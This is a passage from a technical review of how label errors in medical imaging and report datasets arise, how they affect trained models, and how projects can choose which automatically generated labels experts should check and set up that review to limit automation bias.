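When one image in eight was affected, the network had mostly learned the right outlines and could repair the wrong ones. The repair achieved almost nothing when half the images were affected, possibly because the network had learned the error and copied it into the new labels. The flagging rule probably failed too, because it flags outliers and an error in half the images is not an outlier. Random errors were often easier to repair. With a quarter of the images affected, randomly relabelled structures went from 0.53 to 0.93 after repair.

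Better labels did not always produce a much better network. Islam and colleagues found some improvement when label errors were random, especially when they were common. When errors were systematic, they found only small gains, at low error levels. Their abstract says the benefit was greatest under high-error conditions, which matches only the results for random errors.

The test set had about 50 images, and real annotators make messier mistakes than a program does. Islam and colleagues consider their high error levels a worst case, since annotation errors typically affect less than 10% of data. The error rate for one structure in a large public dataset was well above 10%.

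### Original and corrected labels in AbdomenAtlas

*Touchstone Benchmark* (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared a network trained on flawed labels with the same network trained on corrected ones. The flawed labels came from AbdomenAtlas 1.0, a release of 5,195 CT scans. A program that checks whether organs have plausible shapes found errors in 32.4% of the aorta labels, 2.6% of the kidney labels and less than 1% of the others. Most of the aorta errors were incomplete outlines. For example, one source dataset left out part of the upper aorta, while others included it.

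Using models and the checking program, radiologists reduced the detected errors to 5.4% for the aorta and 0.6% for the kidneys. The researchers then retrained ResEncL, a version of nnU-Net. They tested it on 5,160 Johns Hopkins Hospital scans, which radiologists had outlined by hand, and 743 TotalSegmentator scans, which radiologists had labeled with model assistance. The table shows mean Dice scores.

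| Structure | Johns Hopkins, original labels | Johns Hopkins, corrected labels | TotalSegmentator, original labels | TotalSegmentator, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aorta | 0.814 | 0.880 | 0.738 | 0.842 |
| Right kidney | 0.926 | 0.927 | 0.889 | 0.899 |
| Left kidney | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.882 | 0.895 |
| Liver | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.917 | 0.924 |
| Spleen | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
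| Stomach | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| Pancreas | 0.829 | 0.828 | 0.763 | 0.773 |
| Gallbladder | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Inferior vena cava | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.764 | 0.763 |

Correcting the aorta labels clearly helped. Correcting the kidney labels made no practical difference on the hand-outlined scans. On the TotalSegmentator scans, the kidney scores rose by about 0.01, but the stomach score rose by 0.02 even though the correction targeted only the aorta and kidneys. Gains this small may therefore come from retraining alone.

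Bassi and colleagues conclude that current models tolerate an error rate of 2.6% but not 32.4%. The comparison can't show that the rate made the difference, because the aorta errors were also mostly of one kind. If the missing pieces had been spread evenly over all scans, a network trained with a 32.4% error rate would still have marked the aorta wherever its true probability was above 0.74. Most of the aorta should pass that threshold, because it is easy to see on a contrast-enhanced scan. But the errors came partly from particular source datasets. In scans like the ones in those datasets, the upper aorta may have been missing from most of the labels, so the network could have learned to leave it out.

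NexToU and UCTransNet, also trained on the original labels, scored 0.864 and 0.865 for the aorta on the Johns Hopkins scans, close to the result with corrected labels. On the TotalSegmentator scans, they scored only 0.615 and 0.497. A good score at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust to errors in its training labels.

### When errors differ between patient groups

A labeller may miss a finding more often in some patients than in others. Report-derived labels probably miss more enlarged hearts in intensive care patients than in outpatients, because intensive care reports often leave them out. If a labeller misses 10% of positives in one group and 40% in another, and the model can identify a patient's group from the image, then at a cutoff of 0.5 the model will call a patient positive only when the true probability of the finding is above 0.56 in the first group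 and 0.83 in the second.

When a model labels the data, groups of patients for whom it is less accurate get worse pseudo-labels. Bassi and colleagues measured the accuracy of 19 segmentation algorithms across patient groups in the Johns Hopkins scans. Accuracy fell after about age 50 for every algorithm. On average, it was also lower for patients with cancer, for women, and for African American patients compared with white patients. However, many of the best algorithms had no significant difference between the sexes or between these two racial groups.

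If the weaker algorithms labelled that hospital's archive, the pseudo-labels would be less accurate for those patients, and self-training could pass the errors on to the next model. The researchers suggest that African American patients may be underrepresented in the training data, but they could not check this because AbdomenAtlas has no detailed patient information. Organ size could also explain part of the gap between the sexes, since the same boundary error lowers the Dice score more for a smaller organ.

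These are differences in how well outlines overlap, so they don't show that a labeller misses more disease in one group. To find that out, experts have to label a sample from each group. An overall error rate can hide a difference between groups. If 3% of labels are wrong for 9,000 patients and 23% for another 1,000, the overall rate is 5%.

### Unchecked labels at scale

Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ClinFusion*, used generated text to train a model that answers questions about medical images and writes reports. Hospitals had given them 1.5 million CT scans, but privacy agreements kept back the radiologists' reports. The researchers generated substitutes for 1.1 million of the scans:

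1. Segmentation models outlined organs and lesions, and a program turned the outlines into a structured list.
2. For each lesion, the program selected slices that showed it and marked its position.
3. A model that reads both images and text described each marked lesion.
4. The pipeline combined the list and the descriptions into Findings and Impression sections.

Automatic checks rejected outlines with implausible sizes or shapes, compared neighbouring slices and searched the text for unsupported statements. Yuan and colleagues describe no radiologist review at this stage. They added 200,000 public CT studies with high-quality reports, which left about 85% of the combined set with generated text.

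The main risk is missed lesions. The later steps describe only what the segmentation model found, and it covers 29 common lesion types in eight organs. A lesion outside that list will almost always be missing from the generated report, which makes the error systematic. Checking the report for unsupported claims can't fix this, because it can only remove invented lesions.

The larger ClinFusion model had an F1 score of 0.239 for abnormalities in chest CT reports, the highest of the models compared. For abdominal CT, it scored 0.161, below Gemini 3 Flash at 0.234. These scores also depend on the system's design and its other training data, so they do not measure how much the generated reports helped.

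Hémon and colleagues used pseudo-labels because they wanted outlines of 126 structures in 8,290 CT, cone-beam CT and MRI volumes, but each source dataset had labels for only some of them. Their network treats unlabelled voxels as background. If 60% of the scans had no spleen label, most spleens would count as background during training, and the network could learn to leave the spleen out.

Predictions from existing models filled the gaps in the dataset's original labels. A new network learned from the completed labels, then added structures that were still missing and replaced implausible automatic outlines. The next network trained on the result. The original labels stayed unchanged throughout, so each network had a fixed reference that earlier networks' mistakes could not overwrite.

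People reviewed the completed labels and edited 218 of 374 MRI cases from TotalSegmentator (58%) and 16 of 58 from another MRI dataset, mostly because structures were missing. Repeated refinement had not removed this type of error. Hémon and colleagues warn that the labels may still contain systematic errors from the models that generated them, and recommend an expert audit.

Hémon and colleagues also noticed a possible problem in a public test set. TotalSegmentator had Dice scores above 0.99 for 1,714 of 17,740 structures (9.7%) in a newer release of its own CT dataset. Another model, CADS, scored that high for 0.5% of structures, and IMPACT-Seg for none. These close matches suggest, but don't prove, that some reference outlines are TotalSegmentator's own predictions, left almost unchanged. In its comparisons with other models, the team scored only structures that the source datasets had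 originally labelled.

### When uncorrected labels are good enough

Uncorrected labels are reasonable for training on common organs when a check finds few errors and no clear pattern among them. The AbdomenAtlas results suggest that correcting another 2% of kidney outlines would be a poor use of a radiologist's time. Uncorrected labels can also be used in a first stage of training if a second stage uses checked labels, as *CheXbert* did with the output of the *CheXpert* rules.

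Unchecked labels are a poor choice for findings that the labeller tends to miss, such as small tumours or effusions that radiologists leave out of their reports. More data won't help, because each new batch contains the same omission. Wrong answers can do similar harm in reinforcement learning, where a model trained on incorrect risk scores earns a reward for repeating them.

The best way to decide whether a finding's labels need human review is to repeat the AbdomenAtlas experiment on a smaller scale. Experts correct the labels for that finding in part of the training set, and the developers train the same model on the original and corrected versions. They then test both models on cases that experts labelled without seeing any model's suggestions. Repeating the training several times on each version shows how much the scores vary by chance. If correction improves the score by more than that,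 the finding needs human review.

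## Choosing which labels a human must check

When a finding's labels need human review, the project team has to decide which reports experts should check. Checking 100,000 reports at one minute each takes about 1,670 hours, which is more expert time than most projects have. If experts can check only some of the reports, the best way to choose them depends first on how common the finding is.

### How prevalence changes what to review

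Suppose a labeller has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% for a finding present in 1% of 100,000 studies. Of the 1,000 studies with the finding, it detects 950 and misses 50. It also wrongly labels 1,980 of the other 99,000 as positive. That makes 2,930 positive labels, about two thirds of them wrong. An expert who reviews only the positives, at about one a minute, and makes no mistakes removes 1,980 of the 2,030 errors in about 49 hours.

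If the same labeller works on a finding present in 30% of studies, the result is very different:

| | 1% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive labels | 2,930 | 29,900 |
| False positives | 1,980 | 1,400 |
| Negative labels | 97,070 | 70,100 |
| Missed cases | 50 | 1,500 |
| Errors per 100 positive labels | 68 | 4.7 |
| Errors per 100 negative labels | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| Share of errors removed by reviewing all positives | 97.5% | 48% |

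At 30% prevalence, reviewing the positive labels takes ten times as long and leaves more than half the errors uncorrected, because this labeller's missed cases outnumber its false positives once prevalence passes about 29%.

The 50 missed cases in the first example are 0.05% of the labels but 5% of the patients who have the finding. These misses matter little for training if they are spread evenly across kinds of cases, but they matter more if the labeller mostly misses one kind, such as small pneumothoraces.

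An expert reading negative reports at random would take about 32 hours to find each missed case. A second source of information can narrow down which reports to read. If a search for synonyms flagged 3,000 of the negative reports, and 40 of the 50 missed cases were among them, an expert reading the flagged reports would find one missed case for every 75 read. Tools that flag suspect labels after generation serve the same purpose.

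### Routing by confidence

A team that uses a labeller's confidence to choose which labels a human checks needs to know whether the labeller is calibrated. If it is, about 90% of the labels with a confidence of 0.90, for example, are right. If fewer are right, the labeller is overconfident.

Calibration can change with the type of document. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had GPT-4.1 extract terms from 1,000 US drug labels and 100 chest X-ray reports. They calculated its confidence in each term from the probabilities it gave to the term's word fragments. GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of the drug labels and overconfident on the X-ray reports. It did worst on findings that the radiologist described as uncertain. Only 31% of the terms it put in this category were right, and its confidence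 was off by about 0.53 on average.

A single threshold for all categories can also let through a category with many errors. A second language model judged 97.7% of the terms from the drug labels correct, so a project that tolerates 5% error could accept them all. But it judged only 74.3% correct in the section on use in children, which contained less than 2% of the terms and about a fifth of the errors. When Shrestha and Kim set a threshold for each section, all the terms in this section went to review, along with 60% of those on drug interactions.

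In RadAnnotate, Shetty and colleagues set separate thresholds for body parts and for findings that are present, absent or uncertain. They chose the thresholds on 256 examples and tested them on another 255. The table shows the loosest and strictest settings when at least 95% of the labels in an example had to pass.

| Setting | Accepted automatically | Match score, accepted | Match score, sent to experts |
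|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 228 of 255 (89%) | 0.867 | 0.706 |
| Strictest | 137 of 255 (54%) | 0.919 | 0.775 |

The examples sent to experts did have more errors, so the confidence scores were useful. The headline result, that the system can annotate 55 to 90% of reports automatically, is less secure. The 255 "reports" are single sentences, and a full report usually has four or five. If each sentence had a 55% chance of passing and every sentence in a five-sentence report had to pass, only 5% of reports would get through. (Sentences from one report are probably not independent, so the real figure could be higher.)

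Uncertain findings never reached the lowest target score of 0.80. Shetty and colleagues say they therefore sent every example with such a label to an expert. However, their results list a threshold of zero for uncertain findings, which would send none of them to an expert, so it is unclear which rule produced the scores.

As with segmentation, confidence scores cannot flag what the labeller missed. At the strict threshold for findings marked as present, 97.8% of the labels were right, but the system detected only 76.4% of the findings.

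### What a statistical guarantee covers

Some methods choose the threshold so that the error stays below a stated limit. Conformal prediction, for example, uses expert-labelled cases to turn a model's scores into a set of plausible labels for each new case. The user chooses how often the set must contain the true label, such as 90% of the time. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) accepts the model's answer if the set contains exactly one label and otherwise sends the case to an expert.

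The 90% guarantee applies to all cases together. If 800 of 1,000 cases have a single plausible label and all 100 failures are among them, 12.5% of the accepted labels are wrong. The guarantee also requires the new cases and the expert-labelled ones to be like random draws from the same pool.

Shrestha and Kim instead aimed to limit the share of accepted labels that are wrong. With a 10% limit on the X-ray reports, they accepted 41% of GPT-4.1's terms and 80% of Llama 4 Maverick's. Only 87.6% and 87.0% of the accepted terms were correct, so both error rates exceeded the limit. They had chosen the lowest threshold that met the limit on half of the data, with no margin for chance, and the error rate on the other half will often exceed the limit with such a threshold.

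Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, include that margin. Their method has four steps:

1. A model labels every case in the dataset and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a random sample of the cases.
3. For each possible threshold, the method estimates how many errors would enter the dataset if the project accepted every label below it. It uses a cautious upper estimate instead of the average.
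4. Experts label every case from the point at which that estimate exceeds the limit.

The share of wrong labels in the finished dataset is then within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method assumes that the experts are right and that the sample is random. The uncertainty scores don't have to be good, since poor scores only send more cases to the experts.

The researchers tested the method on three sets of news text that GPT-4o had labelled. With the error limit set at 5%, the method reduced the number of labels needed from experts by 14 to 28% and kept the error between 3.8% and 4.6%. A fixed rule that accepted every label with a stated uncertainty below 10% gave error rates of 3.0%, 7.1% and 10.1%, which shows that a cut-off that works for one task can fail badly on another.

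A limit on the overall error rate gives little protection against errors in rare findings. In the 1% example, the labeller is wrong in 2% of studies, so a project with a 5% limit could accept every label without human review, even though two thirds of the positive labels are false. A program that always answered "absent" would miss every true case but be wrong in only 1% of studies. Projects should set a separate limit for each finding, and for positive and negative labels.

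*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that instead limits the share of the model's errors that escape review. Experts check every label below a confidence threshold and a random sample of those above it. An error in the random sample raises the threshold, so experts check more labels, while an error below the threshold lowers it slightly. If experts sample one in 20 of the labels above the threshold, each error they find there counts as 20, to account for the labels they didn't check.

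For a target share α, a spot-check rate γ, a step size η and an expected number of errors n, the expected share E that escapes satisfies

|E − α| ≤ (1/η + 1/γ) / n

If γ and η are both 0.05, the right-hand side is 40/n. For the 2,030 errors in the 1% example, E is within two percentage points of the target. But if a project ran the method on the negative labels alone, it would have only 50 errors and the margin would be 80 points. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. The guarantee also assumes that the expert is always right.

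### Routing by disagreement

A project can also run several models on each case, or one model several times, and send the cases where the outputs differ to an expert. Repeated runs of one model mostly reveal answers that change by chance, so they don't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

Suppose five models answer yes or no, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least four are wrong together is

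5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046

or 46 cases in 100,000. If the project accepts a label whenever at least four models agree, it accepts about 92% of cases and only 0.05% of the accepted labels are wrong. Five voters is a realistic number, since an audit of MedCalc-Bench used five AI agents.

Now suppose that all five models misread the same 5% of cases, perhaps because the instructions they share have a gap. They make independent errors on the other cases, and each model is still wrong 10% of the time overall. At least four models are then wrong together in about 5,000 of 100,000 cases, more than 100 times as many as before. Almost all of these votes are unanimous, so the routing rule accepts them.

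Adding voters does not solve this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error of a majority vote as the number of models grows without limit. In its model, each voter errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a cut-off, and ρ is the correlation between the voters' scores. If each is wrong with probability e, the vote's error approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

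where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With e at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the error never falls below about 3.5%. If ρ is 1, it stays at 10%.

Real models do share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if different companies had made them. (On a yes-or-no label, two wrong models always give the same answer, so what matters there is how often they fail on the same cases.)

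A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Weaker models in the vote explain part of this gap. Choosing more varied models helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that this reduced wrong majority answers on all ten of its benchmarks, but by less than one per 100 questions on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

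### When models agree with each other but not with clinicians

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could replace clinicians as judges. Six Rwandan clinicians and five language models scored about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers, using 11 criteria such as logical reasoning and possible harm. The clinicians discussed large differences between their scores before settling them. The researchers counted a model as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very likely within 0.2 points of theirs on a five-point scale.

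The best model, Claude-4.1-Opus, was equivalent on four of the 11 criteria. A weighted combination of models was equivalent on five, but the researchers chose the weights to fit the clinicians' scores, so that result is probably optimistic. A plain average of all five models was equivalent on only one.

The models agreed with each other more than the clinicians did, with an average kappa of 0.53 against 0.32, but kappa between models and clinicians was only 0.22. A project that trusted the scores these models agreed on would have accepted many that clinicians disputed.

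The clearest failure was on demographic bias, where almost all the models gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians judged some to be biased. Disagreement routing would have sent almost none of these answers to a person.

Models do better on narrower tasks. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852). The Rwandan criteria were broader and needed more local knowledge, which may explain much of the difference. Measured agreement also depends on the choice of human reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a model that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in 51%.

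Models can agree closely with humans overall and yet never use one of the categories. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether chatbots give in to patients who press for unnecessary care. A panel of three models agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians on whether the chatbot gave in (kappa 0.957 and 0.936). But one clinician judged that the chatbot had avoided the question in 5 of the 95 conversations, and the other in 10, while the panel never used that label. Before relying on a panel's vote, a project should compare it with human labels for each category, including the rare ones.

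### Active learning

The methods so far find labels that are likely to be wrong. Active learning instead selects the cases whose expert labels would improve the model most. It uses the same loop as correcting segmentation masks, but the model also selects which cases the experts see next, as in AbdomenAtlas.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, tested four ways of choosing photographs of the retina in which two ophthalmologists marked signs of diabetic eye disease. They started with 81 labelled images and added 50 in each of eight rounds:

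- Random choice ignores the model.
- Low confidence takes the images with the lowest average confidence across the detected lesions.
- The hybrid method takes 70% of the batch by low confidence and the rest at random.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs the model ten times with parts of it randomly switched off, and favours images where confidence is low or varies between runs.

The table shows average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many lesions the model finds with how many of its detections are right. Each value is the mean of three repetitions.

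| Labelled images | Random | Low confidence | Hybrid | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 131 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 231 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 331 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 431 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 481 (all) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Random selection clearly worked best in the first round. Selecting by low confidence did not improve the model, because confidence scores are not very informative after training on only 81 images.

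The researchers recommend switching later to the hybrid method or Monte Carlo dropout, but the evidence for this is weak. The hybrid method's lead over random choice at 431 images was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). By then, any two methods had at least 381 of their 431 images in common, so the comparison is little help in deciding which images are worth labelling.

Another approach is to choose cases that differ from one another. Zhao, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *An Active Learning Pipeline for Biomedical Image Instance Segmentation*, repeatedly picked the piece of a microscope image least like those they had already chosen. With 128 of 1,024 pieces labelled, their model outlined mitochondria (structures inside cells) with an F1 score of 0.600. Random choice gave 0.577, and labelling everything gave 0.635. The gain over random choice is valuable if each label takes an hour, but it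 may not justify the extra engineering if each takes a minute.

A batch chosen by active learning overrepresents unusual cases. A project therefore needs a separate random sample to estimate the error among accepted labels.

### Labels to check whatever the confidence

Experts should check every label in a test set, because errors there distort the score of every model. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high, especially those from the company that made that model, because the key contained some of the same mistakes. More accurate models scored too low, because some of their correct answers were marked wrong.

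Labels for rare, severe findings need human review because a few errors can affect a large share of the patients who have them. Experts should review every positive label, plus any negative label that a text search or a second model suggests may be wrong. Overall accuracy does not reveal these errors, as the unused category in *SycoEval-EM* shows.

Labels from a new hospital or scanner need a check because the thresholds were set on other data. Reports may use different abbreviations, and images may have a different slice thickness, so a labeller can make high-confidence errors of a kind that did not appear in earlier samples. Experts should label a random sample of the first few hundred cases and use it to set new thresholds before the project accepts any labels automatically.

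Groups with few cases, such as children in a mostly adult archive, have little influence on a shared threshold and are too small for a reliable threshold of their own. The drug-label section on use in children had an error rate 11 times the average, which the overall figure did not show. Small groups are also quick to check in full. At one minute per report, checking 500 children's reports takes about eight hours.

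These checks can use up most of the available expert time. Suppose the project in the 1% example has 100 expert hours, enough for 6,000 checks. It uses 1,000 on a test set, 2,930 on the positive labels, 500 on children and 500 on reports from a new hospital, which leaves 1,070. If half of those go to a random sample of the accepted labels, the other 535 can go to the negatives that the synonym search flagged, and would find about seven of the 50 missed cases. Reading the rest of the flagged reports would take another 41 hours and find about 33 more. That is probably worth the time for a nodule that might be cancer, but probably not for a slightly enlarged heart.

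## Setting up the review so that wrong suggestions get corrected

The review budgets in the previous section assume that experts correct every wrong label they check. In practice, reviewers accept many wrong suggestions and change some correct labels. How often they make either mistake depends partly on how the project sets up the task.

### Undercorrection and overcorrection

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measure undercorrection separately from the opposite failure, overcorrection. For a yes-or-no label, let e be the share of suggestions that are wrong, u the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers accept (undercorrection) and o the share of right suggestions that they reject (overcorrection). The error rate after review is then

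e·u + (1 − e)·o

Suppose reviewers accept a share u = 30% of the wrong suggestions and reject a share o = 5% of the right ones. If 20% of the suggestions are wrong, review halves the error rate to 10%. If only 3% are wrong, review raises the error rate to almost 6%, because the reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. Review leaves the error rate unchanged when the share of wrong suggestions is o / (1 − u + o), which is 6.7% for these reviewers.

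A project with a good labeller should therefore have a second person check the rejected suggestions. In the 3% example, reviewers reject about 7% of all labels, and more than two thirds of those rejections are mistakes. This second check takes little work, but it doesn't reduce undercorrection, because a wrong suggestion that a reviewer accepts looks the same in the data as a right one.

### How wrong suggestions affect radiologists

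*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

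In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the program, at least four weeks apart. On 10 of the scans, the program had marked at least one normal vessel as an aneurysm.

The table shows how readers did on mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, and how often they rated a falsely marked vessel as "certainly" free of an aneurysm.

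| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Vessel rated clear, no mark shown | Vessel rated clear, false mark shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The least experienced readers were the most easily misled in both experiments. The most experienced readers' accuracy nearly halved on the mammograms, but the false aneurysm marks did not mislead them. Kim and colleagues had only three readers in each group, so chance could explain some of this difference. The tasks also differ, since a mark on a vessel gives the reader one place to inspect, whereas neighbouring BI-RADS categories can both seem reasonable for the same mammogram.

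The mammography figures probably overstate the harm. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy to 80%, which would make the fall to 20% larger than a fall from unaided accuracy. Sánchez also points out that the error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

The aneurysm program's suggestions also helped readers find more of the aneurysms (97% instead of 88%) and cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds. The inexperienced readers found 100% instead of 69%, but their specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.66. With so few scans, this drop was not statistically significant.

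A missing suggestion can mislead people too. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually high number of errors, but it is directly relevant to draft masks, because a reviewer who sees two tumours outlined may stop looking for a third.

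Warning or training reviewers may not be enough to keep wrong suggestions from misleading them. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI course. Those who received wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect. In another experiment, the same wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Hiding a label's source is therefore a weaker safeguard than hiding the label itself, and a senior colleague's label can mislead a reviewer as much as a model's.

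These experiments all test diagnosis, not dataset labelling. Annotators usually work through far more cases, with less at stake in each, and many are students or residents. That could make automation bias stronger than in the experiments, but if the automated labeller is wrong less often, annotators would have fewer wrong suggestions to accept. The experiments show that experts are susceptible to automation bias, but the percentages they report should not be used in a project's error estimate.

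### Anchoring on a suggested number

Reviewers can also move part of the way towards a suggestion, which is called anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with a model's estimate on screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

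The experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. Some of this gain could come from practice, since the assisted round always came second.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the model's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a wrong classification in 29 of these and replaced a right one with a wrong one in the other 38. So the suggestions improved the average estimate but, by this count, caused more wrong classifications than they fixed.

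Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, which is their share of all 560 assisted estimates. The share of wrong suggestions that overturned a right answer must be higher, because most of the 560 estimates did not involve a right first answer followed by a wrong suggestion. However, an expert whose first estimate is close to the 25% threshold may cross it on a second attempt even without a suggestion, so the model may not have caused all 38 cases.

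To measure anchoring, they fitted a regression:

assisted estimate = constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × model's estimate

When the model's estimate was ten points higher, the expert's final estimate was about 4.4 points higher on average. Experts gave the model's estimate a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Experts with more years of experience relied on the model less.

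The 0.44 probably includes more than anchoring. Even an expert who ignored the model would tend to give a second estimate closer to the model's than the first estimate alone predicts, because the model's estimate and the expert's second estimate both depend on the true percentage. A control group that judged the images twice without help would have shown how much of the effect this explains. The rise under time pressure is open to a similar doubt, since hurried first estimates probably predict the second ones less reliably.

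Anchoring is hard to spot in a labelling project because the reviewer still edits the suggestion. Someone who changes a tumour percentage from 60 to 45 appears to be checking carefully, even if they would have written 30 without seeing the suggestion.

### Effort, bonuses and attitudes

Beck and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, although the task was not medical. They had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

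Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type rejected fewer wrong suggestions and fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but a regression that controlled for other differences found no effect of the typing requirement on accuracy.

The extra effort thus seems to have made people reluctant to reject suggestions. By the formula above, this reluctance can even lower the total error rate when most suggestions are right. It is still harmful if the review is meant to find rare mistakes, because more of them stay in the dataset.

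A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no consistent difference, though it may have been too small. Starting with three wrong suggestions rather than three right ones also made no difference, so a few obvious errors at the start of a session may not keep reviewers alert.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics could explain the result, and they had survey answers for only 1,230 participants. The result is still a reason not to let the people who built a labeller be its only reviewers.

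The kind of error mattered much more than any of these conditions. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of values that broke the project's definitions, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. Similarly, a medical reviewer who doesn't know the project's definition of "mass" might notice "left" where the report has "right" but accept a "mass" that is too small to meet the definition, and a better interface won't prevent that mistake.

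### Whether suggestions helped students label knee X-rays

An experiment on review also needs a reference standard, and the choice of standard can change the result. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* describes a test in which 51 Hungarian high-school students labelled 50 knee X-rays as showing osteoarthritis or not. Each student labelled the set once alone and once with a model, 28 days apart and in random order. The researchers selected the images so that the model's labels matched the public repository's on 35 of the 50.

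In the assisted session, students first gave their own diagnosis. They then saw the model's answer, a confidence score and a heatmap, and could change their diagnosis. Assistance raised their accuracy, measured against the repository's labels, from 60.4% to 65.3% (p = 0.002).

One radiologist and two residents then graded the images independently, without seeing the existing labels, and met to resolve disagreements. They put 23 of the 50 images in the "doubtful" grade between healthy and arthritic. On the other 27, accuracy was 78.4% without assistance and 80.8% with it, not a significant difference (p = 0.178).

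The table shows how the result changed with the labels and images. An odds ratio above 1 means that students did better with assistance.

| Labels used for scoring | Images | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Repository | 23 that the panel found doubtful | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Repository | 27 that the panel found clear | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Panel | 27 clear | 1.16 | 0.178 |
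| Panel, doubtful counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, doubtful counted as arthritic | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the 27 clear images, the two sets of labels gave nearly the same odds ratio. The apparent benefit came mostly from images that the panel could not classify. The model had learned from the repository's labels, so on these images it tended to move students towards the repository's answer, which may have been wrong.

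Assistance may still have helped despite these results. After seeing the model's output, students changed 61 answers from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, a small net gain when judged against the panel's labels (p = 0.046). The experiment had only 27 clear images, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Always answering "arthritis" would have scored 77.8% on those images, about as well as the students did.

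The panel is not a firm standard either. Before the panel met, its members' agreement had a kappa of only 0.181 on the five-grade scale and 0.381 on the yes-or-no question. They also graded the images as more severe on average than the repository did, so they may simply have used stricter standards. The experiment had few images and no expert annotators. Its main lesson is that a project may mistake agreement with labels for accuracy if it tests its review process against the same labels that trained its model.

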